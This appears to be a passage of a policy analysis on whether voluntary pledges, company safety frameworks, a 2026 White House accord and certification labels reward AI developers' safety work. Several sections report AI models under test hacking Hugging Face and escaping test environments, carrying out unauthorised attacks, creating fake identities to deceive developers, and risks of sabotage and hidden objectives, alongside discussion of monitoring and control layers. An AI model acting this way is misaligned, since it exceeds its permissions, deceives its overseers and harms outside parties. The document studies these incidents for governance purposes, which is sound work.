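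The other five have frameworks, but the promise can't explain all of them, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the summit. Meta and xAI first published theirs in February 2025, the month of the deadline, which is probably the strongest evidence that any of these pledges made a developer do something new. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which hadn't signed, still had no framework in 2026. That is consistent with the pledge having had an effect, but they also differ from Meta and xAI in many other ways.

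The promise produced a framework from xAI, but the Institute gave the document a D because it found no procedure linking a dangerous test result to a decision about release.

### The US testing framework of summer 2026

The Trump administration has since obtained two further sets of voluntary commitments. On 2 June 2026 the president signed an order asking developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) describes the order as a retreat from an earlier draft with a much longer review period. The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a release (*Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, Tech Times, 2026).

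Officials finished the testing framework in August, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that it was still secret. According to the most detailed account, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, the framework applies to closed models above a classified threshold of hacking ability and leaves out open-weight models for now. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) also describes the tests as covering what models can do in cyberspace. They could show that a model can break into a hospital's network, but not whether it would try to do so without being told.

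Outsiders can't grade this scheme because they don't know the standard or who has met it. The secrecy has a justification, since publishing a hacking test would help developers train for it and might help attackers, but it also removes most of the public reward for doing well.

Developers may have other reasons to cooperate. One newspaper reports that in June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two of its best models, and that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told the newspaper that companies can't really refuse once the White House considers a model a security risk. If so, any extra testing under this framework would be better evidence that government threats work than that voluntary commitments do.

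### The September 2026 accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 is the first of these American pledges to make alignment one of its main subjects. The White House announced it as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and President Trump published it as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, but Microsoft and Amazon, which had made the 2023 pledges, did not.

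Mascellino sets out its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure that they don't hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and oversees the repairs.

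This is more specific than a promise to advance safety research. It also responds to failures that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed, in which models under test reached systems outside their test environments.

Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no means of enforcement. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump said the companies were "really going to be policing each other." But the external auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, so a rival would learn of a failure only if somebody released the findings.

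The administration has followed up more than its predecessor did in 2023. Its AI task force adopted a charter in October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, and met the six companies on 3 December to agree on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
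|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up its own team to keep watch on the safety of its models |
| End of 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| End of 2026 | Announce how and when it will introduce technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet to check that it is keeping to the accord |

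Outsiders should be able to check some of these commitments, which is an improvement on the 2023 pledges. The order is a little odd, though, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards to assess. The company will also write those standards itself, and the auditor has no deadline for finishing. At the end of January, a board committee may be able to confirm that the controls exist, but probably not that they work.

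The controls may also cover only part of alignment. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as wanting controls that "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas", so that models don't access systems in unexpected ways. A company could do this by isolating its test computers and watching network traffic. These are sensible precautions, but they wouldn't reveal a model that was deceiving its operators about something else.

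AI companies continue to make new pledges. In December 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia accepted ten "Dumfries House Principles", which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* describes their aim as a "human-centred approach" to AI. That would be even harder to grade than the 2023 pledges.

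### What the companies do in private, and what they would have done anyway

Events in 2026 showed that grades based on public evidence can miss problems inside a company. The July edition of the AI Safety Index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its broad tests. Duball relays a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the security of its models months before one of them hacked Hugging Face, and that the company hadn't acted on those concerns. A grader who could see only published test results could not have known this. OpenAI may still have assessed risks better than its competitors, whose internal emails are no more public. Companies that test and disclose more will also report more incidents, so counting known failures wouldn't be a fair replacement for the grades.

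Earlier graders recorded some of what the accord's signatories were already doing, which provides a baseline for measuring what the pledge adds. Wang and colleagues had scored five of the six signatories, all except xAI, and all five had published evidence of both internal and external red-teaming by the end of 2024. If those five announce internal safety teams and outside evaluators by 31 December, they may only be renaming existing arrangements. A better sign of change would be an outsider with the authority to examine their controls, or a board committee that delays a release.

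xAI is a more informative case. In June 2026 the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. If xAI, now part of SpaceX, has a well-staffed one by the deadline, the accord will have a plausible claim to some of the credit. It would have to share that credit with the summer's hacking incidents and the threat of regulation, and somebody outside the company would need to confirm that the team does more than exist.

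## Company safety frameworks: what they commit to and how they were revised

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and hoped other companies would copy it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this a "race to the top". If it works, one careful developer can improve practices across the industry without a certificate, a grade or a law.

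*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives an example from recruiting. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and "almost without fail" those companies become more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. This is plausible, since AI companies compete hard for researchers, but it is an anecdote about an unnamed "practice X" from someone with an interest in its being true. Safety frameworks are a better test because they are public and dated, so outsiders can see who published one, when, and which clauses it shares with a rival's.

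### How frameworks spread

Anthropic's original policy consisted of if-then commitments. For instance, if the company built a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, it would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. Other companies adopted much the same structure under different names.

| Date | Who published a framework | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
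| September 2023 | Anthropic | The British government was preparing the first AI safety summit |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | The summit had taken place in November |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | The Seoul summit opened days later |
| Summer 2024 | Naver and Magic | Both had promised a framework or soon would |
| Early 2025 | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Cohere, G42 and Nvidia | The Seoul promise fell due in February |

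Anthropic (2026) credits its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones "within a few months". OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind took eight, so the phrase slightly understates Google DeepMind's delay. These two are still the most likely cases of imitation, because neither had yet made the Seoul promise and no law required a framework. But both had other reasons to act. Before the 2023 summit, the British government had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies, and the evaluation group now called METR was promoting the same idea to the whole industry.

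Imitation is a weaker explanation for the rest, because Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all waited about 17 months and then published in the month of the Seoul deadline. The prospect of regulation may also have contributed. The EU had passed its AI Act by then, and companies selling models in Europe could see that they would soon need a similar document anyway.

Anthropic's example may still have mattered indirectly, because the Seoul promise covered roughly what Anthropic had already written. If so, a voluntary practice spread because governments adopted it and asked companies to follow it, and competition between companies mattered less than Amodei's story suggests.

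Some evidence suggests that safeguards, as well as documents, spread between companies. Anthropic says that its policy led it to build classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous questions and answers about chemical and biological weapons. It activated them in May 2025 and says that some other companies have since introduced similar ones. Bengio and colleagues confirm that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025, but say the companies did so because their own tests could no longer rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Developers whose models reached the same dangerous ability at about the same time might have built the same filter independently. These safeguards also address misuse rather than alignment.

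### What companies promise

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks for SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted mainly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Companies scored higher for writing that they "will" do something than for writing that they "may".

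The scores are low. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33. The median was 18 per cent, and Cohere came last with 8. (G42, an Emirati company, came third with 24 per cent. SaferAI had helped to write its framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose.)

Stelling and colleagues also worked out what a company would score if it adopted the best clause that any of the twelve had written on each point. The answer is 54 per cent, three times the median and 20 points above Anthropic. This matters for competition on safety because every one of those clauses is public. A company that wanted to match its rivals' safety standing could copy them, and many require no new science. The two leaders haven't even copied each other:

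| Commitment | Anthropic | OpenAI | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A senior executive responsible for risk | 75% | 0% | Anthropic, 75% |
| A standing committee that advises on risk | 10% | 90% | OpenAI, 90% |
| A board committee that oversees risk | 25% | 90% | OpenAI and Naver, 90% |
| A management committee for risk | 0% | 0% | G42, 90% |
| Outside audits | 75% | 50% | G42, 90% |
| Protected ways for staff to raise concerns | 90% | 25% | Anthropic and G42, 90% |

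If the race to the top were strong, these columns would probably be more alike. Companies seem to have copied the idea of a framework, but not the most demanding parts of each other's frameworks.

The gap needs some qualification because the scores come from a single round and can't show whether companies are slowly converging. Taking the highest of twelve scores on every criterion also favours scores that graders set too generously, which pushes the 54 per cent up. Some of the best clauses come from companies that don't build the most capable models, and a company can easily make a promise it doesn't expect to have to keep.

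Stelling and colleagues also graded only the written frameworks, not what the companies did. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results.

### Loss of control

In risk treatment, the part of the assessment that covers safeguards, companies scored lowest on alignment. Stelling and colleagues looked for "assurance processes", ways of showing that a model won't act against its operators even if it could. The median score was 6 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 30 per cent, and nine of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less.

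The companies mostly described research they hoped to do. OpenAI listed properties that would make a model safe, such as being unable to carry out tasks autonomously, but did not say how it would measure them. Google DeepMind described its misalignment thresholds as "exploratory and intended for illustration only". Anthropic promised to develop an argument that its models were safe, but did not explain how it would do so.

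Copying rivals' commitments on hidden objectives wouldn't help a company much. From the best scores on the three relevant criteria, we calculate that a company adopting every leading clause would still get at most 50 per cent, and possibly as little as 25. Competition can spread a good practice once one company has it, but none of the twelve had yet written one down for hidden objectives.

Anthropic's framework led to one substantial piece of alignment work. The version in force until February 2026 required the company to identify and address the main misalignment risks once a model could fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher. In a history of its policy's versions, Anthropic (2026) reports that it didn't think Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed this threshold, but was finding it increasingly hard to be sure. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its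 operators, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This is fairly good evidence that a framework can influence a company's own alignment work, but not that this one influenced any other company's.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's original policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, has no such general commitment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call this version the policy's most significant update yet.

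The main justification in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

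Anthropic also gives two reasons that have received too little attention. The first is that its thresholds were much harder to apply than it had expected. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. The second is that a single company might be unable to implement some of the safeguards Anthropic had planned for later models. The strictest security level defined by RAND, for example, probably requires help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the later safeguards so weakly that it was sure to meet them, but it says it chose not to because that would have defeated the purpose.

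Critics reply that the promise was valuable because it would bind Anthropic when keeping it became difficult. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Some no longer trust safety promises from any AI developer, because they see no reason to expect others to keep such a promise if Anthropic can't. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the change on the forum LessWrong, accepts that people could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast" and that the company was responsible for that impression. One reader replied that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the company was binding itself in this way.

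Anthropic's reasoning about rivals is partly sound, because the developer that is safe alone does worst in the two-developer race described earlier. But Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and it says that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It therefore gave up the pledge before the pledge had put it at that disadvantage. The change also weakens the case for a race to the top. If rivals imitate Anthropic's good examples, they may also notice that it dropped its most demanding promise and suffered little for it.

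Version 3 is stronger in other respects. Anthropic must now publish a list of goals that includes alignment, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It must also argue that its models won't commit serious sabotage, or explain where it falls short. In some circumstances outside experts must review the risk report, and Anthropic can't restrict what they publish, except for confidential details. When Stelling and colleagues assessed the earlier frameworks, all twelve companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside findings.

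The public goals vary in difficulty. By April, Anthropic reported that it had met two of them, including one to launch some ambitious security projects. Launching a project is much easier than completing it, and Anthropic has since replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

### Promises that depend on rivals

The dropped pledge already had an exception, which press accounts tended to overlook. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer built a dangerous model without equivalent protection, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small.

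OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has a similar provision. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. To do so, it must judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's. These conditions are better than an unconditional exception, and the public acknowledgement should let outsiders know if OpenAI uses the provision. But being stricter than a careless rival is not a demanding standard. For example, if OpenAI blocked 95 per cent of attempts to misuse a model and a rival blocked 40 per cent, OpenAI could drop to 60 per cent and still have the stricter safeguards.

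Other companies judge a model's danger relative to what is already available. Meta's strictest threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so Meta's model could fall below that threshold if a rival released an equally dangerous one. Google DeepMind added a clause about rivals' contribution to risk in version 3.0 of its framework, after Anthropic and OpenAI had theirs. Google DeepMind may have reached the idea independently, but the sequence suggests that companies can copy each other's exceptions. It is at least as suggestive as the sequence Anthropic cites for the spread of frameworks.

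The Frontier Model Forum defends relative standards by arguing that fixed thresholds could put careful developers at a disadvantage. Stelling and colleagues point out that, under relative standards, a company that lowers its own standards also lowers the baseline for everyone who measures against it.

Anthropic's version 3 uses comparisons with rivals in the opposite direction as well. It contains three commitments:

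- If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay development as long as necessary to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will match or exceed their safety and delay until it does.
- If one competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

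The last of these is about as close as any company has come to writing competition on safety into its rules. The second resembles the reciprocal agreements that worked fairly well in Han and colleagues' model. But the two commitments leave a large gap between them. If two companies are equally advanced and a third is careless, Anthropic doesn't have to delay anything, and Amodei describes American developers as rarely more than a few months apart.

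### Quiet changes at Google DeepMind and xAI

Anthropic at least explained its revisions at length. Google DeepMind and xAI both revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were assessing them, and neither gave a clear justification for weakening some clauses.

| Company and subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind: when AI speeds up AI research too much | For example, twice the 2020–2024 rate | "Substantially" faster than historical rates |
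| Google DeepMind: its argument that a model is safe | "Will be updated" as tests and threats change | "May be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind: who oversees decisions | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |
| xAI: outside tests of its safeguards | A commitment to hold them | It may give vetted outsiders fuller versions of its publications |
| xAI: reporting to law enforcement | A commitment to notify "immediately" | "May notify" |

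The first row matters most for alignment. A system that doubles the speed of AI research could help build successors that nobody has had time to check. Under the earlier wording, an outsider could at least have argued about whether Google DeepMind had reached that point, but "substantially" leaves that judgment to the company. Version 3.0 weakened some parts of the framework but expanded others. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks it covers and said more about models that might resist their operators.

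xAI's revision is harder to defend. Its draft of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's threshold for hacking ability, and the final framework, released in August, no longer had those thresholds. xAI might have decided that they were badly chosen, but it didn't explain the change, and a company that simply wanted to avoid its own rule would have done the same thing.

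California's SB 53 may have given both companies a reason to be vaguer. Under the law, which the legislature was still considering when they made these changes, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which would make it careful about what it promises. There is no direct evidence that this was the motive, and $1 million is very little to either company.

Looser wording in a safety framework doesn't always lead to worse practice. Anthropic originally promised to run its full tests every three months. In 2024 it admitted to finishing one round three days late, then changed the interval to six months, saying the shorter one made staff rush. Slower, better tests may well have been safer. Stelling and colleagues later gave Anthropic full marks for specifying how often it tests, since few other companies had set any interval.

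### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

The events of 2026 provide a different kind of evidence because companies gave up something valuable. OpenAI's framework commits the company to halt further development when a model reaches a "Critical" level of danger. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its upcoming model, Astra, and paused some of its work (Constantin, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, 2026).

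OpenAI went further on 18 August, pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the decision to the evidence about Astra and the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI models under test. The company planned to isolate its research computers better, do more alignment research and expand its monitoring of the reasoning that models write as they work. The monitoring alone adds a computing overhead of about 20 per cent, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

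The framework probably contributed to the August pauses, since OpenAI cited one of the framework's thresholds. But OpenAI's models had also just attacked another company, which would have put even a developer with no framework under heavy pressure to respond. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework while applying it. The team that assessed these risks was in some upheaval too. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, which the company disputes.

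In late September OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the clearest case of a developer holding back a model because of alignment tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. According to Jackson (*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, 2026), it was also more prone to deception than earlier models.

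The decision was expensive, though OpenAI kept the underlying model to build later versions on. The news came out the day before its annual developer event, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. Jackson also notes that investors had been reacting badly to safety concerns, which makes it unlikely that OpenAI was using the cancellation to advertise how powerful its models were.

The framework doesn't explain this decision well. When Stelling and colleagues assessed it, OpenAI had no measurable threshold for deception or unauthorised action, so "the bar" was presumably an internal standard. The day the news broke, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety reasoning before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI was still working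 on a framework to make this a rule. The practice here seems to have come before the written commitment.

A rival's example doesn't explain the pause much better. OpenAI started pausing work in August, before Amodei's first essay calling for a slowdown appeared in September, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The threat of losing customers to Anthropic also gave OpenAI a reason to release the model rather than withhold it.

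That leaves public pressure and commercial interest, and both probably contributed. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, after a summer of hacking incidents. The exact date is weak evidence of public pressure, though, because OpenAI was confirming a story that The Wall Street Journal had broken. OpenAI also had a commercial motive, since an agent that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. Customers would have noticed, and another hack could have been ruinous.

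OpenAI's earlier release of GPT-6 Astra suggests that public pressure mattered more than commercial incentives. Britain's AI Security Institute found that in simulations the model carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, and that it created fake identities to deceive software developers. The Institute published this only after the release, so OpenAI may not have known the full results. Even so, the commercial case against releasing an agent that attacks people was the same for both models, while the political pressure had grown by the time of GPT-6.1. GPT-6.1 may also have been much worse. Outsiders can't tell without the test results for both models, which is part of Jackson's argument for leaving release decisions to a government instead of the company.

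### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of learning from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his explanation that Anthropic had recently decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to alignment and related projects (Rojas, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, 2026).

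Moving the staff may matter more than the six-week delay, which only postpones the next model. Those 100 skilled people could produce alignment methods that Anthropic, and anyone who reads its research, can use for years.

Version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy did not clearly require the delay. It would have done so only if Anthropic had been well ahead of its rivals, or if those rivals had all been demonstrably safe. Anthropic acted under a sentence it had added in April, stating that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Its defenders can fairly say that dropping the pledge in February didn't stop it from slowing down in November. But the critics' objection still stands, because nobody outside the company could have counted on the delay.

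OpenAI's example may have played a part. Its pauses came three months earlier, and a company loses less by slowing down when a leading competitor has just done the same. If so, OpenAI influenced Anthropic, whereas the usual account of the race to the top has Anthropic leading. There is no sign that Anthropic needed the encouragement, though, and its narrow commercial interest favored not slowing down. Amodei described six weeks as a very substantial delay in such a close race.

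Amodei's explanation fits Denicolò's model better than it fits imitation. In that model, a firm exceeds the rules to show that stricter ones are affordable. In the essay, Amodei proposes legislation that would make all frontier developers assess their risks, accept outside evaluators and limit how fast they advance, and he says Anthropic's voluntary steps show that the company believes in these principles. The firm in the model also expects the stricter rules to burden its rivals more than itself. Anthropic may or may not expect this, but it already has a large safety staff, so it would probably find the proposed rules easier to follow than xAI or Meta would.

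A better test of the delay will come in January. If Anthropic has a standard for alignment and postpones training again because that standard hasn't been met, the delay will have worked like the pause the company used to promise. If training starts on schedule regardless of what the researchers have found, they will have had more time but no power to stop it.

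## Surveys, experiments and market behaviour: who rewards certified safety

In 2026, OpenAI shelved a model and Anthropic delayed a training run, though neither stood to gain a certificate by doing so. Certification is meant to reward such decisions, but it can only do that if someone treats certified developers better than uncertified ones. Consumers, businesses, governments, insurers, investors and employees could all do this. Most of the research is about consumers, partly because they are the easiest to survey.

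### What a label does to people's opinions

Researchers usually study AI labels by describing an imaginary system, telling people that it has a certificate and asking how much they trust it. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, 2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 in Switzerland, using the Digital Trust Label as their example. Survey respondents rated their trust in an AI system and their willingness to use it from 0 to 100, learned about the label, then rated the same system again as if it had earned the label. For high-stakes uses such as medical diagnosis, average trust rose from 49 to 58 and willingness to use the system from 53 to 61. For low-stakes uses such as music recommendations, trust rose by about 7 points and willingness by about 5. The standardised effects were small to medium (0.27 to 0.51).

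Everyone gave both ratings in the same 15-minute survey, so some people may have raised their second rating because they could tell what the researchers were testing. Only 55 per cent agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI. The label's 35 criteria cover security, data protection, reliability of service and fair treatment of users, so even a large effect wouldn't have shown that people value alignment work.

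Showing the label to only some participants avoids the problem of repeated ratings. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments of this kind, and in each one a label increased people's stated intention to use an AI system. The first two experiments recruited 128 and 232 people, mostly through social media, and found gains of 1.1 points and 2.2 to 2.5 points respectively on a seven-point scale. The third used 846 people chosen to resemble the British population and found a gain of only about 0.6 points, or roughly 0.4 standard deviations by our calculation. This is the best estimate of the three, but it still measures stated intentions about an imaginary product.

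The third experiment also measured how a label affects competitors. People who saw a certified system alongside an uncertified one rated their intention to use the uncertified one at 3.0. People who saw two uncertified systems rated the same one at 3.3. If this happened in a real market, developers would lose customers when a rival got certified, which would give them a reason to get certified too, though not necessarily to a strict standard. But the researchers told participants that the second system had no certificate, which a real developer is unlikely to advertise.

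Other experiments found no effect. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine investing an inheritance of €100,000. On average, they gave €51,700 to an AI adviser with no certificate, €54,500 to one certified by TÜV, the German testing organisation, and €56,000 to one with a mathematical proof of correct behaviour. These differences could be due to chance, and trust didn't rise either. The materials warned people that certification didn't guarantee that the adviser worked correctly, a warning that real marketing would probably omit. Learning that the investment had made or lost money affected trust far more than the certificate did.

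Differences in who issues the label may explain some of the disagreement. *In seal we trust* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that AI seals generally didn't raise trust, except among people who trusted the issuing institution. TÜV has tested German cars for decades, whereas the Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would start with no reputation of its own.

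Labels also seem to change impressions more easily than judgements. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) described car AI as "trustworthy" to some of their 478 participants. Those people found it easier to use and more benevolent, but they judged specific scenarios much as others did. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar weakness in negative labels. In an experiment with 2,610 people, some saw a warning that an AI tended to flatter its users. The warnings lowered trust by less than 0.2 standard deviations and did little to stop the AI from influencing people.

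### What consumers choose and pay for

An experiment with real money gives a better idea of how information affects choices. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) paid 330 people for correct answers on tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews. Participants could answer each question themselves or pass it to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90 per cent of the time and bad ones 15 per cent. Some participants saw an accuracy score for each system, but a third of the bad systems had high scores.

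The scores helped participants avoid bad systems, enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems, but didn't make participants use AI more often. Even those who could identify every good system passed only about 58 per cent of their questions to AI. This is fairly encouraging for competition on safety, since a developer can gain from a certificate that attracts its rivals' customers even if the market doesn't grow.

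How much the scores could tell people depended on how many bad systems there were:

| Bad systems out of ten | Systems with a high score | Good systems among them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7 (88%) |
| 6 | 6 | 4 (67%) |
| 9 | 4 | 1 (25%) |

An alignment test that caught two thirds of misaligned models would have the same limitation, since it would be a useful guide if few models were misaligned but a poor one if most were. Participants in the experiment also learned after each question whether the answer was right, whereas customers of a model with a hidden objective might not find out about it for years.

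Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, asked 1,999 American AI users to choose between hypothetical plans and used their choices to estimate what they would pay for particular features. They would pay $11.20 a month to stop human reviewers from reading their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training data. None of the plans offered a safety certificate, so these figures can't be used to estimate what users would pay for one.

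They also show how far stated preferences can be from purchases. More than 80 per cent of the same users said they were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18 per cent had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Ignorance may be part of the reason, since roughly 60 per cent didn't know whether their assistant trained on what they wrote.

People may pay more for a label that completely removes a risk to themselves. In an experiment in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), people bid for a label guaranteeing that their data wouldn't leak, and the average bid was close to optimal under economic theory. No alignment certificate could offer such a guarantee, and it would mostly protect people other than the buyer.

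Zou's figures on trust suggest that a good reputation has a limited effect on sales. Among people who ranked both, 59 per cent trusted Anthropic's Claude more than ChatGPT, and 66 per cent trusted it more than Google's Gemini. But Claude was the main assistant for only 7 per cent of users, compared with 58 per cent for ChatGPT and 25 per cent for Gemini. Its share was much higher in coding, at 33 per cent, where people probably choose it mainly because it is useful.

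Trust may also follow from use. Claude was among the three most trusted assistants for 76 per cent of its users, but for only 41 per cent of people who had heard of it and didn't use it. Zou can't tell whether using Claude made people trust it or people who already trusted it were more likely to use it. A credible certificate could help if non-users don't know how careful a developer is. It would help less if they already know but care more about price, the main reason for 38 per cent of choices in Zou's experiment.

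### Business customers, insurers and investors

Businesses have more to lose from a bad supplier than consumers do, and can hire people to read a certificate properly. They already insist on some certificates, such as SOC 2 for data protection. To reward alignment, they would have to refuse to buy a model without, say, deception tests, or pay more for one that had passed them. Public evidence of such contracts is hard to find.

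Zou's survey offers indirect evidence of which AI products employers choose. Employers or schools pay for access for 20 per cent of Microsoft Copilot users, compared with 11 per cent of Claude users and 7 per cent of ChatGPT users. Yet respondents who ranked Copilot against ChatGPT or Gemini trusted Copilot less. Microsoft holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but so do several of its competitors, so the certificate can't explain Copilot's lead. A more likely explanation is that many employers already buy other Microsoft software.

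Insurers are further along, since companies that sell AI agents can already use the AIUC-1 certificate to get insurance. The reward may still be too small to affect how frontier developers train their models. Suppose an agent company pays $200,000 a year for cover and a certificate saves it a quarter of that. The $50,000 would pay for some extra testing of the agent, but Brundage and colleagues put the cost of even the most basic frontier audit at $300,000 or more. (The premium and the discount are invented.)

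Investors say they value responsible practice, but few say they can assess it well. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, 73 per cent of whom agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially. Only 27 per cent felt they had the expertise in-house, and 14 per cent rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. A certificate could fill this gap. But the sample is small, and investors who agree with a survey statement may not be willing to turn down a profitable investment.

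Investors also had reason to worry about safety in 2026, when hacking incidents were hurting AI companies. Pressure from investors encourages developers to avoid failures that become public. It is a weaker incentive to reduce the risk of a catastrophe, because shareholders can lose only what they invested, however much harm the company does.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can create demand for a certificate by buying only certified products, as American agencies do with Energy Star. It can also punish a supplier for being more restrictive than the law requires. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but they couldn't agree on how the military could use Claude. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't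 use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes.

When the negotiations failed, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The designation restricts both the military's use of Claude and defence contractors' use of it in their Pentagon work, so Anthropic could lose far more than one contract.

The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). An army that depends on a system has good reason to care whether the supplier can change how the system behaves, especially if the supplier objects to some of the army's plans.

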